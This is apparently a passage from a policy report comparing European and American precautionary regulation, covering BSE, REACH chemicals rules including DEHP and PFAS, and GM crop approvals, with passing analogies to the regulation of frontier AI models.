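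Britain then became extremely cautious. In 1997 its agriculture ministry estimated that nerve tissue attached to the bones in T-bone steaks and rib joints carried a 5 per cent chance of causing one extra human case a year nationwide, a risk of about one in a billion for each person. The government still banned the sale of beef on the bone until 1999.

The American rule on blood rested on even thinner evidence. In August 1999 the FDA told blood banks to reject anyone who had spent more than six months in Britain between 1980 and 1996. Nobody had recorded a transmission of the disease through human blood, and the agency said that it did not know whether this could happen. In 2002 it cut the limit to three months in Britain, or five years anywhere in Europe. It expected the tighter rule to exclude about 5 per cent of donors and to remove 72 per cent of the remaining risk, for a total reduction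 of 90 per cent since 1999. (The 1999 rule alone must then have removed about 64 per cent.)

These percentages do not show how large the initial risk was. Blood shortages also kill people, and New York imported a quarter of its supply from Europe. Wiener and Rogers found little evidence that any government had carefully weighed one danger against the other. The fear proved reasonable in 2004, when British doctors reported the first probable transmission by transfusion. In 2022, the FDA dropped its limits on blood donation by people who had lived in Britain.

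European countries were slower than the United States to restrict blood donors who had spent time in Britain, but they did more than Vogel suggested when he wrote in 2003 that none had a similar restriction. Britain could not practically exclude its own population, so it filtered white cells out of donated blood and authorised its health service to import plasma. Because blood was short, France refused in February 2000 to exclude donors who had travelled to Britain. But IRGC lists France among five EU countries that have since restricted donors who lived in Britain for more than six or twelve months.

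Differences in who stood to lose can explain much of this pattern. An import ban cost American farmers nothing and may have helped them, while a British ban on domestic beef meant ruining Britain's own farmers. The United States was slower to adopt the feed ban, which did fall on American farmers. In 2000 France defied EU law to keep out British beef, yet accepted blood from people who might have eaten that beef in Britain. Keeping out the beef cost French farmers nothing, but refusing the blood would have harmed French patients. The American blood rule fits this explanation less well because it was expensive at home.

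The case also shows that "earlier" can mean earlier by date or earlier relative to the first domestic cases. The EU banned the suspect feed three years before the United States did, but only after European cattle had fallen ill, whereas the American ban came before any cow in the United States had tested positive.

### Famous cases or a random sample?

In 2013 the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* published reviews of the two books, with replies. Adam Burgess and Bill Durodié complained that *The Reality of Precaution* focused on details and missed the larger picture. According to Wiener and colleagues, Burgess granted that their evidence was better but still leaned toward Vogel, who he thought had captured the character of European precaution. Burgess thought much of that precaution was symbolic politics about identity.

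Wiener and colleagues answered that nobody can know how relative strictness has changed overall without a representative sample of risks. In their sample, Europe had become relatively stricter on a few risks and the United States on a few others, while relative strictness had not changed on most. Vogel's cases were well researched, but he chose them because they were prominent, so they could not support a general claim. Readers then accept such a claim because it matches what they already believe. If European precaution is largely symbolic, as Burgess believes, that supports the group's view that Europe and the United States differ more in rhetoric than in rules.

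Well-known cases also exaggerate how often the two sides differ, because when both regulate a risk in the same way, no trade dispute follows and newspapers have little to report. Vogel does have some evidence that the stricter side changed. Europeans used to complain about American rules, such as fuel economy standards and a ban on tuna imports to protect dolphins, whereas disputes over newer rules mostly involve Americans complaining about European ones. But governments complain about rules that hurt their own exporters, so the complaints also reflect what each side exports.

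A random sample is the right tool for finding out whether Europe is generally stricter, but it is much less suited to forecasting how Europe will regulate one new and controversial technology. The sample included sake and roller coasters, which have little in common with frontier models. Frontier models are new, only a few large companies make them, and experts disagree about whether they could cause a catastrophe. Genetically modified crops, nuclear power and supersonic aircraft look like closer comparisons, and Vogel is right that cases like these deserve separate study.

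But his selection can't provide it, because he did not define the class of important risks and then draw cases from it. Some obvious candidates point the other way. In 1971 Congress refused to fund a supersonic airliner after environmental groups warned of sonic booms, pollution of the upper atmosphere and changes in the weather, while Britain and France carried on with theirs. Wiener and Rogers also count nuclear energy among the risks on which the United States was more cautious. A proper test would list every major new technology since 1970 before looking at how anyone regulated it, and then score them all. Neither group did this, and the list might be too short to show a clear pattern.

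### Why the stricter side varies

Vogel's three causes are meant to explain a general shift, so they do little to explain why Europe was strict about hormones but relaxed about smoking. Wiener and colleagues argue that the timing of the third cause, the criteria for judging rules, doesn't fit. American presidents began to require cost-benefit analysis of new rules under Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan, about a decade before 1990. The EU introduced its own version from 2001. If such analysis restrains precaution, it should have held back the United States before 1990 and Europe after 2001, the reverse of the shift Vogel describes. He could reply that the American requirement took years to have an effect, and that the EU wrote precaution into its treaty in 1992, when his theory predicts it would.

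Crises explain more, since each side tightened its rules after its own scandals. BSE damaged European trust in food regulators just as companies were introducing genetically modified soya, and the share of people in Britain strongly opposed to genetically modified food rose from 29 to 40 per cent between 1996 and 1998. Vogel himself compares this with the United States after thalidomide and the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. But a scandal does not reliably produce caution about the next similar risk. More than 1,000 French haemophiliacs died after officials let HIV-contaminated blood reach patients, and senior medical officials went to prison, yet in 2000 France declined to screen out donors who might carry the human form of BSE.

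Trade interests sometimes matter too. The EU banned rBST, a hormone that makes cows give more milk, after its own veterinary committee had found no danger to people. Wiener and Rogers report that officials feared for small dairy farms and were already subsidising a milk surplus. American support for a global phase-out of CFCs was partly due to American companies' lead in making substitutes. But protectionism can't explain gun control, speed limits or the American blood rule.

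The role of public fear is harder to assess. Europeans may resist genetically modified crops and rBST because they regard them as unnatural. But surveys found that Europeans and Americans were similarly afraid of nuclear power, even though their policies on it differed. Wiener and Rogers doubted that anyone had enough comparable data to test whether fear explains the differences in policy.

Institutional differences best explain why Europe sounds more cautious. Proportional representation brought Green parties into European parliaments and governments, and a campaign that wins in one EU country can soon put its issue on the agenda in Brussels. In the United States, citizens can sue to enforce what a law or treaty says. Wiener and Rogers suggest that American negotiators avoid strong precautionary language because courts might apply it, while Europeans sign more readily because they treat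 it as an aspiration. American courts also award damages more generously, which makes advance rules less urgent. Almost every US state shields blood banks from such claims, which may be one reason the FDA acted so strictly on blood. These differences do not predict which side will be stricter on a given risk.

### Comparisons since 2013

The IRGC's 2017 report, based on a study commissioned by the European Parliament's trade committee, compares rules on food, cars, chemicals and medicines. It concludes that the two sides are mostly similar, with exceptions in both directions. Of its ten food cases, the EU was stricter on genetically modified organisms and on hormones and antibiotics in livestock, while the United States was stricter on BSE, trans fats, unpasteurised dairy products and small toys hidden in food. American limits on exhaust pollution were also stricter than Europe's and more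 vigorously enforced. The report is not independent support for Wiener's group, because it relies heavily on their work and its food cases were picked for prominence and diversity.

Some of its American examples also long predate 1990. The model code behind the American milk rules dates from 1924, and the law that keeps Kinder Surprise eggs off American shelves from 1938. These examples count against the idea that Europe is stricter overall, but not against Vogel's claim about rules adopted since 1990. Trans fats are a better test of that claim. Denmark limited these artery-clogging fats in 2003, the same year the FDA decided to require food labels to list them. In 2015 the FDA gave companies three years to remove partially hydrogenated oils, the main source. It estimated the benefits over 20 years at $140 billion and the costs at $6 billion. The EU did not adopt a general limit until 2019.

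Since January 2025 American policy has moved further from Europe's on climate change and closer to it on food dyes. President Trump ordered the country out of the Paris climate agreement on his first day back in office, and in July 2025 the EPA proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for its limits on vehicle emissions. In April 2025 the same administration announced that it would work with companies to phase out petroleum-based food dyes, which European regulators had acted on earlier. Vogel's account of Republican opposition fits the climate decisions well but the food dye announcement less well.

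### How much the region predicts

Region is almost useless for predicting how the balance of precaution changed for a risk picked at random. Fewer than a third of the 100 sampled risks shifted toward greater European precaution, and even among the risks whose balance changed, only three in five did. Europe may have a clearer lead on new products that arouse public opposition, as it did on hormones and genetically modified crops, but the evidence for that is a handful of chosen cases.

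It is more useful to know who would bear the cost of a restriction, what has recently gone wrong, and whether an existing law already requires approval. Most leading frontier model developers are American, so strict European rules would fall largely on foreign companies, much as the American ban on beef fell on British farmers. That is a reason to expect Europe to have stricter rules on paper, even if Europeans are no more cautious by temperament, but we can't infer from it whether Europe would enforce them.

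## Burden of proof on the producer: the record of REACH

REACH, the EU's regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals, took effect in 2007, too late to be included in the 100-risk study. Few laws put the burden of proof on so many producers at once. Its supporters and opponents both made numerical forecasts before it passed, so it is also one of the few precautionary laws whose actual costs can be compared with expectations.

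### Old chemicals and new ones

Before REACH, the rules for a chemical depended on when it was first sold in Europe. The *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018) puts the number of substances already on sale there before 1981 at 100,106. Companies could keep selling these without new tests, but they had to register any chemical introduced later once volumes reached 10 kilograms a year. Firms therefore had a reason to stick with old, untested substances instead of inventing safer ones.

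Officials had to find out which of the old chemicals were dangerous. Under a 1993 regulation they picked priority substances, asked manufacturers for data, assessed the risks and proposed measures. The manufacturers gained nothing by answering quickly, and the work went slowly. In 1999 the Commission's research centre found that the basic data needed for even a rough first risk assessment were public for fewer than a fifth of the chemicals. The European Commission notes that the US National Academy of Sciences had found much the same share in the 1980s.

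The main argument for moving the burden of proof to producers is that when authorities bore it, the company that could test a chemical most easily had the least reason to do so. EU environment ministers agreed in 1998 that chemicals policy needed a review, and the Commission proposed REACH in October 2003 under the motto "no data, no market".

### The four procedures

For most chemicals, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne a year must send the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) a registration dossier on the substance's properties and safe use before it can sell the substance. Companies that register the same substance must share test results and costs, to avoid repeating animal tests. The earlier law had a threshold of 10 kilograms for new chemicals, so REACH was looser for inventors in this respect.

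A company must supply more data the more tonnes of a substance it makes or imports, a rough measure of how many people will come into contact with it.

| Tonnes a year per company | Main data | Deadline for old chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Basic properties, irritation, gene damage in bacteria | 2018 |
| 10–100 | Also a 28-day animal study and a report on safe use | 2018 |
| 100–1,000 | Also a 90-day animal study and effects on unborn young | 2013 |
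| Over 1,000 | Also further reproduction studies and sometimes cancer studies | 2010 |

The 2010 deadline also covered any chemical known to cause cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm, from one tonne a year.

During evaluation, ECHA checks whether each dossier contains the necessary data and whether the animal tests a company proposes are needed. National authorities investigate individual substances that worry them and can demand further studies.

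Authorisation is for substances "of very high concern", such as carcinogens and chemicals that build up in the body and hardly break down. ECHA or a member state proposes a substance for a public waiting list, the Candidate List. The Commission can then move it to the authorisation list and set a "sunset date", after which nobody may use it in the EU without permission. Companies apply for each use separately. One ECHA committee assesses the risk and another the economic consequences, and the Commission decides after a vote by the member states. It can grant permission if the applicant controls the risk adequately, or otherwise if the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

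A restriction limits or bans a substance throughout the EU, including in imported goods. Here the burden of proof returns to the authorities, and a member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, must show an unacceptable risk. A shorter procedure without the committees is available for consumer products that contain substances known to cause cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm.

REACH is milder than the strong form of the precautionary principle. Companies must supply information about most chemicals but need permission only for the most dangerous ones, and they can get that permission without proving safety.

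### DEHP, from registration to restriction

DEHP is an oily liquid that makes PVC plastic soft enough for flooring, cables and hoses. It is one of the phthalates, several of which harm reproduction. The EU limited its use in toys in 2005, so regulators knew about the hazard before REACH began.

ECHA put DEHP on the Candidate List in October 2008, and 25 companies registered it. In February 2011 the European Commission moved it to the authorisation list, with a sunset date of February 2015. Only three manufacturers applied for permission to continue. The Commission reports that EU production of DEHP and two related phthalates fell by more than half between 2010 and 2015, and takes this as a sign that companies were replacing them.

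Authorisation covers only the use of a substance inside the EU. A European flooring factory needed permission to use DEHP, while an importer could bring in finished flooring that contained it. In 2011 Denmark proposed a restriction on DEHP and three other phthalates that would have covered imports. ECHA's risk committee did not find that current exposure justified a restriction, and the Commission dropped the proposal. ECHA and Denmark tried again in 2016 with new measurements of phthalates in people's urine, and this time the committees agreed. Since July 2020 most consumer goods, European or imported, may contain no more than 0.1 per cent of the four substances.

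That was nearly 12 years after ECHA listed DEHP. The reversed burden of proof worked fairly quickly on European manufacturers, most of whom gave up without applying. Closing the gap for imports took much longer because the authorities had to prove the risk themselves.

### Forecast and actual costs

Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, initially estimated that REACH would cost industry €20 billion to €30 billion in total. The German industry federation paid the consultancy Arthur D. Little for a study that projected, in its worst case, the loss of 2.35 million jobs in Germany and more than a fifth of production. ChemSec, a group that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, reports both estimates in its article *Industry predicted the costs of REACH* (2019). In 2003 the Commission forecast direct costs of €2.3 billion over 11 years.

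The figure of 2.35 million was the most extreme of several scenarios, and the consultants published it in 2002, before the Commission presented its proposal. Losses on that scale did not occur. German unemployment fell in the decade after 2007, and ChemSec reports that Europe's leading chemical companies raised their revenues by about 10 per cent in 2017. Other factors also affect jobs and revenues, so this can't show that REACH caused no losses, but a loss as large as the worst case would have been hard to miss.

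More than half of the Commission's €2.3 billion estimate was for testing (€1.25 billion). The rest was for registration (€500 million), ECHA's fees (€300 million), safety data sheets for customers (€250 million) and applications for authorisation (€100 million), less €100 million that companies would save on new chemicals. In 2011 prices the total is €2.6 billion. Based on figures in the European Commission's staff evaluation, it divides roughly as follows.

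| Deadline | Tonnes a year | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Over 1,000 | €1.15 billion | €2.1 billion |
| 2013 | 100–1,000 | €0.55 billion | €0.46 billion |
| 2018 | 1–100 | €0.88 billion | Up to €1.36 billion, estimated in advance |
| All | | €2.6 billion | Up to €3.9 billion |

The Commission's headline cost estimate of €2.3 billion to €2.6 billion covers only the first two deadlines. The upper end is the sum of the two later estimates. The lower end leaves out payments between companies, which the evaluation assumes to be 11 per cent of the total. These payments give a company joining a registration access to tests that another company has already paid for, so they are not a cost to the industry as a whole.

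The Commission had forecast €1.7 billion for the same two deadlines, so costs overran by 35 to 53 per cent. The staff evaluation calls the result "in the range" of the 2003 forecast, but that is true only if one compares the cost of two deadlines with the forecast for all three. The overrun came entirely from the 2010 deadline. Companies used computer models to predict a chemical's toxicity from its structure less often than the Commission had expected.

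Both estimates are fairly uncertain. The 2010 estimate comes from an industry survey with a range of €1.1 billion to €4.1 billion, and the 2013 estimate depends on answers from 86 companies.

ChemSec puts the final cost of all three registration deadlines at €3 billion, or 0.048 per cent of the industry's sales over the same 11 years. It compares this with Cefic's forecast and concludes that industry was wrong by about €22 billion. But Cefic was forecasting the total cost of REACH, and registration is only part of that. Restrictions also cost money. ECHA's *Costs and benefits of REACH restrictions proposed between 2016-2020* (2021) puts the cost of those from the years up to 2016 at €290 million a year, which would add at most about €3 billion over the 11 years. Nobody has added up what companies spent on replacing substances to avoid authorisation. Cefic's figure still looks several times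 too high, but by less than ChemSec claims.

An average share of sales also doesn't show how costs differed between companies. Nearly a third of companies in a survey for the Commission said that a substance they made or used had disappeared from the EU market because of registration costs. These were mostly speciality chemicals with small volumes and thin profits, and the Commission found no evidence that their loss had caused serious damage across the EU. About a fifth of companies raised their prices. Small and medium-sized firms paid a median of €11,899 per substance to produce and translate safety data sheets, against €8,016 for large ones.

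### The projection of €100 billion in benefits

The Commission compares these costs with benefits "in the order of EUR 100 billion over 25-30 years". Half of this is for human health over 30 years and half is for the environment over 25 years. Both are estimates discounted to present value, not measured benefits.

The health figure dates from the 2003 impact assessment, which used what the Commission called an illustrative scenario. Based on World Bank estimates, it supposed that chemicals cause about 1 per cent of all disease in the EU. It then assumed that REACH would prevent a tenth of that. If REACH prevented a twentieth, the benefit would be half as large, and nobody had data to choose between the two. The environmental figure comes from a 2005 study that put the benefit at "up to" €50 billion. In 2018 the staff evaluation gave the same amounts as "at least" €50 billion each, although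 its annex says that no one had quantified the overall benefits since the earlier studies. Most people interviewed for another study expected REACH to improve health in the long run but could not yet name an example.

REACH's effect on health is hard to measure because cancers take decades to develop and have many causes, and because REACH works alongside older laws on workplaces and product labels. By 2018, officials could measure only the steps that should lead to better health. Among 7,709 substances that appeared in both the 2005 and 2016 records, the number that companies themselves labelled as carcinogenic had nearly quadrupled. In a business survey, 53 per cent of companies said REACH had led them to improve how they manage risks at work. An index of chemical risks that combines toxicity and exposure fell between 2007 and 2016.

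These figures make it likely that REACH has prevented some illness, but we can't tell from them whether the benefit is closer to €10 billion or €100 billion.

### What restrictions cost and prevent

The data on restrictions are better, because each proposal includes an estimate of its costs and benefits. In a 2021 study, ECHA gathered these estimates for 33 restrictions proposed since 2010. The costs are mostly the extra expense of switching to a safer substance or technology. The benefits are avoided illnesses, which analysts value by adding up medical bills, lost work and what people would pay to avoid the suffering.

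Only 12 of the 33 restrictions have estimates in euros for both benefits and costs. For these 12, the benefits come to about €2.1 billion a year, roughly four times the costs of €0.5 billion. One of them covers chromium VI, a compound that can form when leather is tanned and that causes skin allergies. This restriction should prevent about 10,800 new allergies a year, a benefit of some €350 million, and costs about €100 million.

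The other 21 restrictions cost about €1.2 billion a year, and most of their benefits are not valued in money. ECHA counts 95,000 tonnes of emissions avoided, at roughly €12 a kilogram. That average is of limited use because a kilogram of one substance can do far more harm than a kilogram of another. ECHA's economic committee accepted a cost of €464 a kilogram for a flame retardant and €1,649 for PFOA, a chemical used in non-stick coatings.

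A more cautious comparison sets the €2.1 billion in benefits against the €1.7 billion cost of all 33 restrictions. The benefits still exceed the cost, even if the avoided emissions are valued at zero.

But all these figures are forecasts from before the restrictions took effect, and ECHA did not check them afterward. Some of the 33 were still waiting for the Commission's decision. ECHA left out proposals that its committees or the Commission had rejected, which is reasonable for judging the rules themselves but omits the effort spent on those proposals. It also converted totals for different periods into yearly averages without adjusting for inflation. In doubtful cases it chose the higher cost or the lower benefit, which biases the results against REACH.

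The totals also depend on a few large cases. One restriction accounts for up to €955 million of the €1.7 billion in yearly costs. An earlier group of nine restrictions had yearly benefits of €380 million and costs of €170 million, but about €350 million of the benefits came from the chromium VI restriction. The other eight cost about €70 million a year and brought about €30 million in benefits that were given a monetary value, plus some 70 tonnes of avoided emissions. Whether those eight were worthwhile depends on how much harm the emissions would have done.

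### Incomplete dossiers

By 2018 companies had filed 90,637 registrations for 21,601 substances, according to ChemSec. That is far fewer substances than the 100,106 old chemicals, presumably because many of those were no longer sold or were sold in amounts below one tonne. Even so, the registrations contain far more information than any authority had before.

Much of the safety data that companies file under REACH is incomplete. When a dossier arrives, the European Chemicals Agency checks whether anything is missing, but not whether the contents are adequate. The law originally required it to examine only 5 per cent of dossiers in each tonnage band in depth, which the European Commission raised to 20 per cent in 2020. A company could therefore file weak data and keep selling. The Commission listed deficient dossiers first among the problems that needed urgent action. The same risk arises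 with any rule that makes producers document the safety of their own products, including AI models.

It gives two reasons. REACH tells companies to avoid animal tests where they can, so some infer a chemical's effects from a similar one even when the comparison is poor. Companies and authorities also judge the same hazards differently. Correcting a dossier took 461 days on average, excluding testing time. By 2016 ECHA had made 1,907 requests for the most important missing studies, at a cost to companies of about €200 million.

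### Slow authorisation and similar substitutes

By March 2016, nearly nine years after REACH took effect, the authorisation list had 31 substances. By the end of that year, companies had submitted 111 applications, and ECHA's committees had given opinions on 60. An application cost nearly €230,000 per use in 2013 and about €120,000 by 2016. Companies complained less about the fees than about not knowing whether they could keep using substances that their factories were built for.

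A flat ban would also have ended the uses covered by those 60 applications, which were worth €4.6 billion to €6.4 billion a year, against damage to health of €230 million to €340 million. The benefits were therefore at least 14 times the harm. These figures draw on the applicants' own assessments, and applicants have an incentive to overstate the benefits. But even if they had overstated them tenfold, permission would still have made sense for most of these uses.

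Listing a substance pushes companies to replace it, but sometimes with a close relative that turns out to be no better. Officials call this regrettable substitution. In a survey that the European Commission cites, 35 per cent of companies had replaced at least one substance with a chemical that later raised concerns. This happened most often within families of similar molecules, such as phthalates, bisphenols and brominated flame retardants. Regulating one substance at a time makes it more likely, because the untested relative is legal until somebody makes a new case against it.

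Legislators intended REACH as a precautionary law. Yet the Commission found no evidence that officials were applying the precautionary principle to newer risks such as nanomaterials, hormone-disrupting chemicals and mixtures, and its annex describes a "current lack of application". Officials mostly waited for the data before acting.

### Imports and inspections

In 2026 ECHA's network of national inspectors reported on 2,603 inspections in 29 countries. One in three of the substances they checked in imported mixtures lacked the required registration, and 16 per cent of the restricted substances they checked broke the rules. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background note for environment ministers, calls this a significant compliance gap and adds that parcels sent directly from online shops make inspection harder.

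The inspectors targeted their checks, so the share among all imports may well be lower. Still, European producers that pay for registration compete with importers that don't. The same rule applies to both, but inspectors enforce it more strictly against companies with factories they can visit.

### American chemicals law before and after 2016

In the United States, the burden of proof stayed with the authority for much longer. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the market without a review. Before the EPA could require a company to test one, it had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that many people were exposed to it, and it often needed data to show either.

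A company gave the EPA 90 days' notice of a new chemical and could go ahead unless the agency objected. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that only about 15 per cent of these notices included any health or safety test results. The EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 old chemicals, and had restricted five chemicals or groups of chemicals since 1976.

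Asbestos was the most famous failure. The EPA banned most uses in 1989 after ten years of work. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban because the agency had not shown that the ban was the "least burdensome" way to deal with the risk, as the law then required. The EPA did not ban another existing chemical under that part of the law until 2019. The EU had prohibited asbestos by 2005 under the rules that preceded REACH, so it did not need a reversed burden of proof to act before the US.

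Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016 with votes from both parties. The EPA no longer has to find the least burdensome rule. It must judge whether a chemical is too risky without considering cost, which it weighs only when choosing how to reduce the risk. It must evaluate at least 20 high-priority chemicals at a time, under deadlines, and it can order tests more easily. A company can't start making a new chemical until the agency has reached a decision on it.

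The reform only partly closed the gap with Europe. American law still does not require a minimum set of data for every chemical, and the EPA must still establish the risk of an old chemical. The EPA chose DEHP for evaluation in December 2019, a year after the EU adopted its wider restriction, although Congress had limited DEHP in toys in 2008.

The comparison is closer on bans. In 2024 the EPA prohibited the remaining uses of chrysotile asbestos, the only type still imported. That December it banned all uses of trichloroethylene, a solvent that causes cancer, though it postponed parts of the rule in 2025 while companies challenged it in court. The American rule was stricter on paper than the EU's approach, which had put trichloroethylene on the authorisation list but let some companies keep using it under exposure limits. Europe's clear lead is in making companies produce information about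 ordinary chemicals.

### The shelved revision

The Commission announced in October 2020 that it would revise REACH to tighten the checks on dossiers and imports, identify dangerous substances better, and simplify authorisation and restriction. It postponed the proposal several times before finishing a first version in September 2025. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal body for checking impact assessments, rejected that version on 26 September.

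On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose a full revision of REACH. She argued that companies needed legal certainty and that this was the wrong time to reopen the law. The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) describes the decision as a response to growing pressure from member states, especially Germany, and from political parties. European chemical makers were struggling with high energy costs and foreign competition.

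The Commission can still change the technical annexes through a procedure that leaves out the Parliament, and it has promised to simplify them and strengthen enforcement. It could use this procedure to ask for more data on chemicals made in small amounts. It no longer appears to be considering a duty to register polymers, the large molecules that make up plastics. Simplification could save companies money without weakening protection, but the gaps in the law that the revision was meant to fix remain. Europe kept its strict rule but gave up an attempt to make it work better, partly for fear that the debate would harm a struggling industry.

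### The PFAS restriction

The largest restriction ever proposed under REACH, on PFAS, is still going ahead. PFAS are synthetic chemicals that repel water and grease and break down so slowly that people call them "forever chemicals". Companies use them in rainwear, frying pans, medical devices and semiconductor plants. Studies link some of them to cancer and infertility. *EU failing to protect consumers from 'forever chemicals'* (Huppe, 2026) reports an estimate of €52 billion to €84 billion a year for the resulting healthcare costs in Europe. That is more in one year than the Commission expected REACH to save in health over 30 years, though the gap mainly shows how far such estimates can differ.

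PFAS illustrate most of REACH's weaknesses. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU approach to PFAS (“forever chemicals”)* (2026) concludes that "no data, no market" has remained largely theoretical for these chemicals, because the law has not produced enough information to assess the hazards of most of them. Restricting a single PFAS takes five years on average, and companies often switch to another PFAS. The Court also found in a survey that a third of member states made no targeted checks on PFAS under chemicals law between 2020 and 2025.

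Five national authorities therefore proposed in January 2023 to restrict all PFAS. *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*, a summary by the law firm CMS, puts the number at about 14,000 substances. The proposal is much closer to the strong form of precaution than the rest of REACH is. Nobody has tested most of these substances, and the case for restricting them is that they all persist so long that any release is almost irreversible. Anyone who wants to keep a use must argue for an exemption. The objection is that a ban on the whole group will catch harmless substances and uses that have no substitute.

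ECHA's risk committee adopted its final opinion on 2 March 2026. It found that existing rules do not sufficiently control PFAS emissions, and that any exemptions should come with labels, safe disposal instructions and other controls (ECHA, 2026). The economic committee followed on 19 November, almost five and a half years after the process formally began, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. The committee supports a broad restriction with exemptions for particular uses.

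The Commission now has to turn the two opinions into a draft law, on which the member states will vote. It plans the draft for early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026). Some member states have already passed stricter national limits. The auditors note that no one has started a new EU procedure against any individual PFAS since the five countries made their proposal.

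## Approval before release: the record of genetically modified crops

REACH lets a company sell most chemicals once it has registered them. The EU is stricter about genetically modified (GM) crops, which are plants whose DNA has been altered directly in the laboratory. Nobody may grow a GM crop in Europe, or import it as food or animal feed, until the authorities have approved that particular product. This comes close to the strong form of the precautionary principle, because a product stays off the market while its application is undecided.

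Farmers outside Europe began growing GM crops on a large scale in 1996. Almost all the varieties they have planted since then are herbicide-tolerant, insect-resistant, or both. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, that kills the plants around them. Insect-resistant crops carry a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) and make a toxin that kills certain larvae.

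### From application to vote

A company applies through a national authority and submits its own studies of the plant's genes, composition, toxicity and effects on the environment. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks, assesses the studies together with national scientific bodies and publishes an opinion. The public then has a month to comment, according to notices in the European Commission's *Plants section*. The Commission drafts a decision based mainly on EFSA's opinion, though the law also lets it consider "other legitimate factors".

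Member states vote on the draft in a standing committee and, if they reach no decision there, again in an appeal committee. Approval or rejection takes a qualified majority, which since November 2014 has meant at least 55 per cent of the countries, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Abstentions count for neither side, so if four or more countries with over 35 per cent of the population abstain, the rest can neither approve nor reject the product. The result is then "no opinion", and the Commission decides alone. It may not shelve the application, because when a law bans a product until it is approved, the authority must answer within a reasonable time.

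In practice, almost every decision has ended this way. Member states had never reached a qualified majority for or against a GM product under the 2003 law on GM food and feed, according to the European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015). They had reached one in 1998, but support for growing GM crops then fell.

| Year | Crop for cultivation | For | Against | Abstained | Qualified majority |
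|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | MON810 maize | 10 | 1 | 4 | Yes, in favour |
| 2007 | Amflora potato | 10 | 11 | 6 | No |
| 2009 | 1507 maize and Bt11 maize | 6 | 12 | 7 | No |
| 2014 | 1507 maize (informal vote) | 5 | 19 | 4 | No |

In 2001 the American company Pioneer applied for EU approval of 1507 maize, an insect-resistant variety it had developed. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had failed in its duty to act on the application. When the 28 member countries considered the maize in 2014, 19 opposed it, but they fell short of the weighted majority needed to reject it because larger countries' votes counted for more under the rules of the time.

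### The American approach

American regulators focus more on what a new plant does than on how its breeder made it. Congress passed no special law for GM crops. Instead, three agencies apply existing laws under a framework the White House issued in 1986. The FDA treats food from GM plants like other food and holds the producer responsible for its safety. Companies voluntarily consult the agency before they sell a new variety. The Department of Agriculture checks whether the plant could harm other plants, and once it clears a variety, farmers can grow it without further permission. The EPA treats crops that make their own insecticide, such as Bt crops, as pesticides, so they need approval before sale.

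This approach is less consistent than it sounds. For decades the Department of Agriculture's authority depended largely on whether the developer had used DNA from a plant pest, such as the soil bacterium that breeders often use to carry new genes into a plant. Two plants with the same trait could therefore fall under different rules if breeders had made them differently. The larger difference from Europe is that American agencies decide without a vote by state governments.

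### The moratorium and the WTO ruling

GM soya reached European ports in 1996, during the mad cow crisis. In June 1999 the governments of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe the resulting moratorium as a political decision to wait for a more rigorous system. No law imposed it, and the EU officially denied that it existed. Approvals resumed in May 2004, when the EU allowed imports of a GM sweetcorn.

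The United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the World Trade Organization in May 2003. American industry groups estimated that they had lost about $300 million a year in exports since 1998, according to *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium* from CORDIS, the EU's research news service. The WTO panel published its findings in September 2006, and the US Trade Representative's case summary, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, gives the grounds for them.

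The panel found that a general moratorium had been in force from June 1999 to August 2003 and had led to "undue delays" in approval, which the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health forbids. It found the same fault for 24 of the 27 products named in the complaints. It also ruled against national bans on products the EU had already approved, because the governments had not based them on adequate risk assessments.

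The panel rejected the other claims against the EU's own conduct. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, it classed the moratorium as a procedural decision to delay, so the duty to base safety measures on a risk assessment did not apply. The complainants had not challenged Europe's right to require approval before sale, according to the Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*. The panel also declined to settle the legal status of the precautionary principle, according to a press report republished by the campaign network Our World Is Not for Sale. Europe could still require approval and refuse it on the basis of a risk assessment, but it could not leave applications unanswered.

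The EU replied that the panel had judged a situation that no longer existed. In January 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate with trade measures, and a month later both sides agreed to put the request on hold. The USTR page still lists the dispute as pending.

### Imported feed and empty fields

In 2013, nine years after approvals had resumed, European farmers grew GM crops on 148,660 hectares, equal to 1.5 per cent of the EU's maize area. Spain accounted for 92 per cent of those hectares. MON810 maize was the only GM crop farmers could legally plant, and nine governments had banned it.

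European livestock ate GM soya in large quantities. According to the European Commission, imports met over 60 per cent of the EU's need for plant protein in 2013. Brazil, Argentina, the United States and Paraguay supplied 89 per cent of feed imports, and between 89 and 100 per cent of the soya grown in those countries was GM. If the shipments matched what farmers there planted, at least 83 per cent of the imports were GM. The true share was probably a little lower, since some buyers paid extra for non-GM soya. The European Parliament (2015) heard in an October debate that farmers used GM feed even in countries whose governments voted against GM products.

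Votes on GM feed ended in "no opinion", as votes on cultivation did, although more countries usually voted for the feed than against it. The Commission then approved it. Labelling rules helped to make the feed trade less visible to shoppers. Any food with more than 0.9 per cent of GM material in an ingredient must carry a label, and many supermarkets chose not to stock such food. But meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed need no label.

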